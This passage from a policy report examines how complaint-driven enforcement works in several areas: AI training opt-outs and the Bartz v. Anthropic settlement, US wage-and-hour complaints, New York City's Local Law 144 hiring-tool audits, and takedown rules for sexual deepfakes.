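Even if the owner found out, she could not easily undo the effect of the copying. A video site can delete an infringing clip in seconds, but deleting a book from an AI company's training data does not reverse the changes that training made to the model's parameters, which the model also uses for everything else. The only sure way to remove the book's influence is to train the model again without it, which for a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" a text, but it is hard to show that the text is gone rather than just harder to extract. An objection is therefore most useful before the copying, when the owner is least likely to know that anyone plans to copy her work.

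### Opting out in advance

The oldest way to object early is robots.txt, a text file in which a website owner lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, should avoid. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to avoid the whole site. The owner has to add them before the crawler visits, and she has to know the name of each crawler she wants to turn away, unless she wants to turn away all of them. The file is only a request and can't block a crawler that ignores it.

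The robots.txt format is also limited. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement, points out that a robots.txt file cannot separate training from search, state a price or check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. Owners can refuse training and stay in search results only if companies use a separate crawler for each. OpenAI does, but more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve more than one purpose. Blocking crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land (2026) cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

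European Union law gives such signals legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for material online. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Rightholders must know that the permission exists and what form a valid reservation takes, and they must make the reservation before the mining.

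It is hard to say what form a reservation of rights must take, as Lawenda (2026) shows by comparing five countries in *Who sets the consent signal?* German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also calls for metadata, and Slovak law specifies no form. A Hamburg court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, but the appeal court called the question disputed. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, so an owner who blocks every crawler she has heard of may still not have reserved her rights.

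Copyright covers works, but in practice owners attach these signals to websites. The novelist can block every crawler on her own site without affecting a copy in a pirate library or on a fan's page. The directive permits mining only of copies the miner can lawfully access, so she could object to the use of a pirated copy, but only if she knew about it.

### Who sets the signal

In October 2026, Lawenda measured how many websites opt out of AI training. He checked every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country-code domain recorded by Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers train on. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% for German domains to 3.82% for Czech ones.

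One company's default setting produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, which hosts online shops, began adding a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they chose otherwise. Across the companies Lawenda studied, 60% to 95% of sites carried an opt-out when it was on by default, but no more than 2.1% did when the owner had to switch it on.

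Owners of sites that have not opted out may be happy to supply training data, may never have heard of the choice, or may have had their hosting company make it for them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists, who have more at stake than most site owners, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, although most did not trust the companies to comply. Awareness may have risen since, but uptake of optional settings was low in 2026. Lawenda warns against assuming that every owner who has not opted out is unaware of the choice, since owners of small sites may want AI search tools to find them.

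His count is also too low because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely enter its archive, so a list drawn from the archive misses many of the owners who objected. In a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Even in the random sample, more than 95% of reachable sites had not opted out.

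### Whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues also set up their own websites to see which crawlers followed robots.txt. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl did, but ByteDance's did not. Most of the newer measurements concern page fetchers, which load a page when a user asks a chatbot a question.

The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring to publishers. In the second quarter of 2025, 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025). Digiday reports that the share reached 30% in the fourth quarter. PPC Land reports about 15% for Europe in the first half of 2026, but that figure counts page fetchers that reached forbidden addresses, so the lower number does not show that compliance improved. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on nearly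 half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt.

TollBit has a commercial interest in high numbers, and it counts any request to a forbidden address as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised. In December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt. OpenAI reasons that a person asked for the page, so rules for automatic crawling may not apply. Anthropic says that all three of its bots comply, including the one that fetches pages for users.

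Independent tests found the same difference. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two servers they controlled, between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They put a tag in each address so they could trace a request to a service even if the fetcher hid its identity. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no requests for robots.txt from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's, which presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests per question. Their robots.txt files allowed all crawlers, so they did not test whether any service would break an explicit ban. But a fetcher that never reads the file, and has no copy from elsewhere, would comply with a ban only by chance.

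A site that blocks an AI company's own bots may still turn up in that company's chatbot answers. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different invented details, such as a person's home town, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a detail that only one scraper had received, the researchers could infer that this scraper had supplied it. Some chatbots repeated details served only to search engines' crawlers, and robots.txt did little to prevent this once a search engine had indexed the page. The method lets an outsider detect hidden copying, but only if she plants the markers beforehand. The experiment covered live answers, not training, so the 2024 tests are still the more direct evidence about training crawlers.

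### The complaint contact in the EU code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models may sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt when they crawl for training data, according to NEMO's summary for museums, *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. They also promise to name an electronic contact for copyright complaints from rightholders. Under the conditions Culture Action Europe quotes, a signatory must handle a complaint diligently and within a reasonable time if it is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one.

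A rightholder who uses this contact does so after the copying, and must already know which company copied what and have some evidence of it. A website owner may be able to do this, because her server logs can show that a named crawler took a forbidden page at a certain time, but the novelist has no logs for a pirate library. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but under the Commission's template they list the most heavily scraped web domains, not individual books.

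The complaint also has less effect than a section 512 notice. The code sets no deadline in days and does not oblige a company to remove the work if the complaint is justified. But signing the code does not in itself mean that a company complies with copyright law, so a rightholder can still sue.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had already acknowledged training on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books whose contents outsiders had examined. Anthropic's larger downloads came to light only when the lawsuit forced it to hand over its records, which showed that it had taken about seven million books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

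In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites (AP, 2026). The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The payment therefore compensated authors for the downloads, the part of the process that had left records. They would have received nothing under the same ruling if Anthropic had bought every book.

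To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These dates matter because US law allows statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss, only for works registered in time. Without those damages, an author might recover little more than the price of a copy.

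These conditions excluded most of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that 482,460 works qualified, about 7% of the seven million, and that foreign works and works without a US registration were the vast majority of those copied. Even allowing for duplicates, the owners of most of the books received nothing for the same conduct. Some of them objected, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says the most substantial objections came from outside the class, but the court declined to consider these because the objectors were not members. Owners outside the class can still sue on their own, but usually without the statutory damages that would make a suit worth bringing.

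The settlement pays about $3,000 per qualifying work before fees, four times the statutory minimum of $750. The statutory maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement would have come to more than $72 billion across the list, which gave Anthropic a good reason to settle. The payment works out to about $214 for each of the seven million books, still far more than a second-hand copy costs. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books and scanned them, which Judge Alsup held to be lawful.

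By the deadline on 30 March 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%, up from 54% eleven days earlier, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The usual rate in class actions is around 10%. Large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of the titles and presumably filed in bulk, so the share of individual authors who responded is probably lower. But the rate also shows how readily people will claim when someone else finds the copying for them. The court's administrator wrote to owners, offered a searchable list of titles and told them how much they could expect. This was possible partly because the registration rule limited claims to books with an owner on record.

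The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, as the Authors Guild explains. It does not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model.

### Opting out or asking first

The main argument for an opt-out system is that developers cannot license everything they train on. A large training set contains billions of web pages, many by people nobody can identify, and asking permission would often cost more than the page is worth. At $3,000 each, the seven million books in *Bartz* would have cost $21 billion. Even with payment available and a court-appointed administrator looking for the owners, nobody claimed 41,970 of the listed works. Requiring permission would also favour the richest developers and could remove much of the training data in smaller languages.

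The argument for asking first is that a developer knows what it intends to copy, when and why, while the owner usually knows none of this. Under an opt-out system, millions of people must guard against copying that nobody will tell them about. Developers also don't have to negotiate work by work, since a publisher or a collecting society can license thousands of titles in one contract, as music societies do for radio. In *Bartz*, owners claimed more than 440,000 titles within months. The argument that asking first is impractical is therefore strong for forum posts and personal web pages but much weaker for published books.

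Lawenda's figures complicate both positions. If hardly anyone changes a setting, the outcome depends mostly on the default, and a legislature choosing between the two systems is largely choosing that default. A duty to ask would not guarantee an informed answer, because a platform could put the permission in terms of service that its users never read.

The EU has chosen an opt-out system, but important details were still undecided in October 2026. The Commission had consulted on which opt-out protocols developers should recognise but had not yet published a list. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves copying, and whether Article 4 applies to such training. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not yet ruled in the Hamburg case.

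The United States has no general rule of either kind. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer may train on lawfully acquired books without asking and despite any objection, but the case settled before an appeals court reviewed it. Days after his ruling, another judge in the same court wrote, in a suit against Meta, that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A Senate bill called the TRAIN Act, first introduced in 2024, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records if she believes in good faith that it used her work. She would not have to sue to get the records, as the *Bartz* authors did, but she would still have to suspect the right company.

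In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let owners opt out, much like the EU's. Most respondents to its consultation wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and musicians released a silent album in protest. In March 2026 the government gave up its preference for the opt-out without adopting another plan. Unless Parliament changes the law, commercial developers who copy works for training in Britain need permission first. Enforcing that rule also depends on what an owner can prove. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in London, but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

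## Complaints by workers and job applicants

If enforcement that relies on complaints works anywhere, it should work for a cook whose employer pays her for 35 hours when she worked 40. She has most of the evidence that the novelist lacks, since she knows her hours, has a payslip, and knows who issued it. In the United States she can also complain to a government agency for free.

### Complaints and violations across industries

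The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets a national minimum wage and requires extra pay for overtime. The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor enforces it, mostly by responding to workers' complaints. Complaints prompted 76% of the division's investigations in 2008, according to *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, a 2010 report to the division by the economist David Weil, who later ran it. The division has never had enough staff to visit most employers without a complaint. It had 1,000 investigators for 22.6 million workers in 1948, and 779 for more than 143 million in May 2020, or one for every 184,000, according to *Maintaining effective U.S. labor standards enforcement through the coronavirus recession* (Fine, Galvin and colleagues, 2020).

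With so few investigators, relying on complaints makes sense if the worst workplaces produce the most complaints. Weil and Amanda Pyles tested this in research they began publishing in 2005. They compared complaints from each industry with separate estimates of how well its employers complied with wage and workplace safety laws. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* reports that compliance explained only a small part of the wide variation in complaint rates between industries. Weil later used this work to make what he called a conservative estimate of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

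Complaints can mislead an agency about where the most violations are, because workers in some industries complain less often per violation than workers in others. If every industry had 130 violations per complaint, the industries with the most complaints would also have the most violations, and investigators would go to the right places. Fine and her co-authors compared complaints to San Francisco's labour office from 2005 to 2018 with estimates of how many workers were earning less than the minimum wage. They estimated 19 violations per complaint in repair and maintenance and 50 in construction, but more than 800 in social assistance and more than 1,300 in private households, which employ cleaners and nannies. For the same number of violations, repair workers complained nearly 70 times as often as household workers.

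These ratios are rough. The researchers estimate violations by comparing the hourly wages people report in a government survey with the legal minimum, and some people misremember or round their pay. One complaint can also lead an investigator to examine a whole workplace, so 1,300 violations per complaint does not mean that the other 1,299 went without a remedy. But these problems probably affect most industries, and they seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 19 and 1,300.

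Researchers at Rutgers University found a gap of similar size in Oregon. They estimated that between 88,000 and 128,000 workers a year earned less than the state minimum wage from 2010 to 2020. The state's labour bureau received an average of 443 claims a year, or one for every 200 to 290 underpaid workers. Some of those claims were about overtime, so the gap for the minimum wage alone is wider.

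The workers whom employers underpay most are often the least likely to complain. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, illegally low pay was about twice as common among non-citizens as among citizens, and non-citizens also have more to fear from contact with the government. An agency that relies on complaints will send few investigators to the industries that employ these workers. Fine and colleagues write that in such a system, "quiet industries are presumed to be compliant industries".

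### What underpaid workers do

*Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) used a survey of hourly workers in US shops and restaurants. The survey asked the same people about both violations and complaints, so it can show what individual workers did about a violation, which comparing industries cannot. Conference slides on an earlier version of the work (Costa, Schneider and Weil, 2024) describe a sample of 14,196 workers reached through Facebook and Instagram.

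The survey measured violations by asking about experiences such as working off the clock, finding a changed time record or missing out on tips, so it could capture some violations that workers had not recognised. The sample was not random, though. People with a grievance about work may be more likely to answer an online survey about work, and weighting the answers by age or sex does not correct for that.

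The published study found that 38% of workers had experienced violations, including 31% who had experienced serious ones involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. Of the workers with violations, 26.5% complained to someone, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. In these industries, then, 14 of every 1,000 affected workers reported to an agency, compared with 20 complaints for every 1,000 breaches in the invented example at the start of this report.

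Some of the people who went to a manager presumably got their money and had no reason to go further, so 1.4% is not the share of workers who wanted help and asked for it. But the agency does not hear about complaints made only to a manager. In an earlier survey of low-wage industries in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, 95.5% of workers who complained about conditions did so orally to a supervisor or employer (National Employment Law Project, 2015). A worker who complains orally also has little proof of it if her manager later punishes her.

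Others stay silent because they do not know the rule. Fine and colleagues report that 35% of working registered voters in an April 2020 California survey thought they would get no pay if they caught COVID-19 and missed two weeks of work, although California had for years required employers to provide paid sick leave. Some of these people were independent contractors, whom the law did not cover, and others may have known the law and doubted their employer would follow it. The survey could not separate these reasons.

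### Fear of retaliation

Weil and colleagues attribute the gap between violations and complaints to workers' fear of retaliation. Their survey covered retaliation through demotion, discipline, lost promotions, shorter hours, and worse schedules or tasks. Most of these cost an employer little and are hard to prove. If the cook complains and wins five hours' pay a week, her manager can cut her schedule by ten hours and say that business was slow.

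Some workers who complain risk worse retaliation than a cut in hours. A Rutgers release (2025) on fast-food workers in Los Angeles describes a lawsuit in which a woman says her employer made her work many unpaid hours and altered her records. She also alleges that the employer threatened to report her to immigration authorities when she exercised her rights. A threat like that can keep everyone in a kitchen from complaining if some of the other cooks also lack legal status.

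US wage law forbids retaliation, but this ban is also enforced only when someone complains. A worker whose hours were cut after she complained must report the retaliation, often to the agency that took her first complaint, and prove her manager's intent. By then she has already lost income and still has rent to pay. The problem persists even in California, which gives workers more rights than most states do. The Shift Project's *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, which draws on a 2024 survey of 980 workers at 98 of the state's largest service firms, notes that the people in the worst conditions are often the most afraid to use the laws meant to protect them.

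Workers' fear of complaining should also grow when jobs are scarce. Fine and colleagues estimate that between 2007 and 2013, each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state went with a rise of almost one percentage point in the chance that a low-wage worker earned less than the minimum wage. They expected complaints to fall in the 2020 recession, because people with few other job prospects hold on to the job they have, but they had no complaint data from 2020 to test this. If they are right, an agency could see complaints fall in the same years that violations rise.

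### One complaint, many beneficiaries

Even a worker who isn't afraid may have too little reason to complain, because most of the benefit goes to other people. An employer who leaves hours off one cook's pay usually does it to the others, and an investigation can recover money for all of them. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because everyone in the kitchen gets it, whether or not they helped bring it about. *Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (Weil, 2004) uses this idea to explain why workers underuse their legal rights.

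Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer underpays each of 20 cooks by the same amount, *X* dollars a year, and that a complaint would certainly recover it. Complaining costs whoever does it $1,500 in time and risk. A cook who considers only her own pay complains if

*X* > 1,500

For the 20 cooks together, a complaint is worthwhile if

20 × *X* > 1,500

which is true whenever *X* is more than $75. If the employer takes between $75 and $1,500 from each cook, a complaint would leave the group better off, but no single cook has reason to make it. At the top of that range the employer keeps almost $30,000 a year. In Weil's version the workers differ, and the one who minds the violation most decides whether anybody complains. The result is the same, because even she leaves her colleagues' gains out of the calculation.

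The cooks could agree to pay $75 each to whichever of them complains. But they would have to trust each other to pay, and the manager would still know who complained. A union can solve both problems. It uses dues to act for all its members, its staff already know the procedure, and its contract usually limits the employer's power to dismiss people. Weil's review of earlier studies found that unionised workplaces had more safety inspections, longer ones and higher penalties, and were more likely to pay overtime properly.

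More complaints do not always mean better compliance. Weil found that unions made lawsuits more likely under the US law requiring notice of mass layoffs, but did not make workers more likely to get the notice. Unions may also file complaints as a bargaining tactic. Campaign groups and legal charities can tell workers about their rights, but they work from outside the workplace and can do little to stop a manager from firing someone.

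In the 2026 study, union members complained to the government at about eight times the rate of other workers. This may be partly because people who are willing to challenge an employer are also more willing to organise. The average complaint rate was only 1.4%, so the rate for union members was at most about 11%, and roughly nine in ten union members with a violation did not go to an agency. Many would have used the union's own grievance procedure instead.

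Even if a worker complains, the government may not investigate. The Wage and Hour Division lost 25% of its investigators between 2010 and 2019 and kept up with its cases partly by not investigating low-priority complaints, according to *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office. An employer who is caught and repays the missing wages without a fine has had the use of that money interest-free. In 2006 the division fined employers in only 46% of the cases in which it returned to a workplace and found violations again, Weil reported.

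Weil advised the division to get more out of the complaints it already had. A complaint from an industry with many violations and few complaints should lead to a wide investigation, since there are probably many more complaints that nobody made. One from an industry where violations are rare and complaints common might need only a phone call. He also suggested handling the roughly 340 hotel complaints that the division investigated each year as a single project, to see which owners and brands appeared repeatedly. This approach makes better use of the few complaints workers make, but it still depends on someone in the industry complaining.

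### Local Law 144 and the tools it covers

A job applicant has no payslip to check, no colleagues to compare experiences with and no union. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit and a notice, which are meant to make up for some of this.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified result, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision about hiring or promotion. Under the city's narrow definition of "substantially", a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives the result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

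Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. Suppose each combines the product's CV score with an interview. An employer that gives the score 60% of the weight needs an audit, while one that gives it 45% does not. Applicants cannot see the weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of how employers responded to the law. The law also places no duties on the vendors, who usually know more about how the tool works than the employers who lease it.

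If the employer accepts that the law applies, its independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how highly it scores them, and compares the groups using an impact ratio. For selection, this is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and is a reason to look further.

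New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty under the law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's lawmakers relied on applicants to read the audits and avoid bad tools, and on employers to drop tools that would embarrass them. Changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 also require notice, but they prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

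The notice must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. But the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. An applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere. If she gets a human reviewer, the law does not require anyone to tell her how biased that reviewer is.

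Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. On the narrowest reading, an employer that broke the law every day for a year would owe at most $547,500. With the 1% chance of a penalty in the invented chain, the expected fine would be about $5,500.

Occasionally an applicant does find out why they were rejected. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) over software that automatically rejected older applicants. It was the first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias. According to the EEOC's complaint, one woman applied with her real date of birth and was turned down, then applied again with a later one and got an interview. Reapplying revealed the reason because the software applied a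 fixed age limit and answered quickly. If a tool ranked hundreds of people by score and the employer replied weeks later, she would learn very little from a second application.

### What the Cornell students found

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the city began to enforce the law, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job-seekers for *Null Compliance*. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

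Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students found the searches slow and frustrating, and often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. One company had posted an audit along with a long statement saying it believed the law did not apply to its tool.

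The researchers could not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because they could not tell why the students had found no audit or notice. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover its tool. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or emailed applicants a notice that the students could not see because they did not apply. Other employers might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and not published it.

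The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, because they did not know how many the law covered. If 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean 90% of covered employers had published one. If 200 did, it would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law.

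The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its report before the students started, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers could not find out why the employer removed the report, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

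Withholding a bad result can be rational for an employer. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published ratio of 0.70 as evidence in a discrimination case, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks a city fine that depends on someone complaining. The federal risk has shrunk since the study, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on statistical disparities, though private plaintiffs can still sue. Published audits are therefore a poor guide for applicants to tools without a published audit.

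Some groups are missing even from the published audits. The city lets auditors leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. Across the audits, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous people. An Indigenous applicant could therefore read a compliant audit and learn nothing about how the tool treats Indigenous people.

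*Null Compliance* recommends that employers no longer decide whether the law covers their tools. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result, and employers would file their audits in one public place. An employer that used such a tool and filed no audit would then be breaking the law. A city official or a journalist could identify these employers by comparing the filed audits with a list of employers that use the tools, if someone had such a list.

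### The Comptroller's audit

The state Comptroller's December 2025 audit covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. To test the complaint process, the auditors made 12 calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. Three reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Staff sent most of the rest to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary for the consultancy DCI, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department's website did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool.

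Twelve calls are too few to give a precise rate. But if only one caller in four got through, the two complaints the city received in those two years might represent about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city with millions of jobs. Bad call handling therefore cannot explain most of the lack of complaints, and it is more likely that hardly anyone tried to complain.

The department once looked for violations without waiting for a complaint, when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found potential problems that the department had missed, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but didn't use the workbook or consult the office. The Comptroller's staff presumed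 that the same failings went beyond these 32 companies.

The choice of companies was also a problem. The department took the 32 from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. Even a perfect review of them would have missed the worst offenders, the employers that ignored the law altogether.

The sources disagree on whether the department may investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no power to do so. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. They suggested starting with federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which could identify employers and vendors that use such tools. The department's defence supports the auditors' reading of the law, because it attributed its reliance on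 complaints to a shortage of resources, not a lack of legal power.

The department also replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done little to look for any. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to question employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Most of these changes would help someone who already suspects a violation. The department declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

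In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers they might expect more investigations and higher penalties. In late August, a Washington Legal Foundation briefing on new rules for AI in hiring still presented the December audit as the development to note under Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, which is a different question from why rejected applicants do not complain.

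## Sexual deepfakes and the 48-hour removal rule

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, made without that person's consent. A woman who finds one of herself knows at once that it is fake and that she never agreed to it, whereas a rejected job applicant may never find out that a scoring tool harmed her. The woman in the deepfake needs the site to remove it quickly. Before May 2026, no US federal law required a site to do that just because the person depicted objected.

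She could still ask the site to remove the picture. Most large sites have a policy against non-consensual nudity and a form for reporting it. If she owned the copyright in the picture, she could also send a notice under section 512.

### Fifty test images on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to report non-consensual nude images on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face-recognition and reverse-image searches that the pictures did not resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures. The researchers then posed as the women and reported 25 of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement.

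X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours (20.3 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the accounts behind them. In the three weeks the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against those accounts.

Even if X dealt with reports about more popular posts first, that cannot explain the difference, because the test posts averaged about eight views each and those reported for copyright had just as few as the others. X reported removing more than 150,000 posts under its nudity policy in the first half of 2024, according to Candid.Technology. Without the number of reports X received, that total doesn't show how many victims it ignored.

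Most victims of deepfakes cannot use the faster route, a copyright notice. The researchers told X that they owned the copyright in the pictures, but copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, and a victim did not make the deepfake. At best she may have a claim if someone built it from a selfie. The notice must also include her name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture, who may be a former partner harassing her.

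### Why X answered one kind of report

If X had ignored the 25 copyright notices, it could have lost the section 512 safe harbour and risked being sued. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, broadly protects US sites from liability for what their users post, but *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it does not cover intellectual property. When X ignored the 25 nudity reports, it broke only its own policy, which no outside body enforced. Qiwei Li, who led both studies, told the University of Michigan's news service that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't (Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*).

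Legal pressure works only on hosts that worry about American courts. The second study, by Li and colleagues, examined more than 54,000 copyright notices about non-consensual intimate images, which listed over 85 million web addresses. The median address stayed online for more than 45 days after the notice, and hosts removed only 5.39% within 48 hours. Google was faster, and when a notice concerned a private image rather than a performer's commercial work, it dropped more than half of the addresses from its search results within 48 hours. The sites named most often in these private notices were small, and many hosts are outside the United States, where the threat of an American copyright suit means little.

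The 45-day figure probably overstates the usual delay. It is based on removal times for a much smaller set of notices, about 1,560 in the first version of the paper. These came from the Lumen archive, which receives many of its notices from Google. People often write to Google only after a host has refused or ignored them, so hosts that remove images promptly rarely appear in the data, and some hosts that do appear may never have received a notice.

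But even a delay a tenth as long would have been too long to prevent much of the harm. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) simulated how illegal posts spread through a social network. With an expected delay of less than nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content by 95% to 100%. Removal after more than a day cut it far less, and every platform in the audit took longer than that.

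### What the Take It Down Act requires

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025. One part makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, with up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if it is a child. This part covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are software-made or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The other part requires platforms to remove such images on request and gave them a year to prepare.

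The removal rule applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post. It also applies to any site that publishes non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. Email providers, internet access providers, and most sites that choose their own content are exempt.

Only the person in the image, or someone she has authorised, can make a binding request. The request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and her contact details. She does not have to own the copyright or swear to anything under penalty of perjury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule, says in its guidance for businesses that she does not need an account on the platform.

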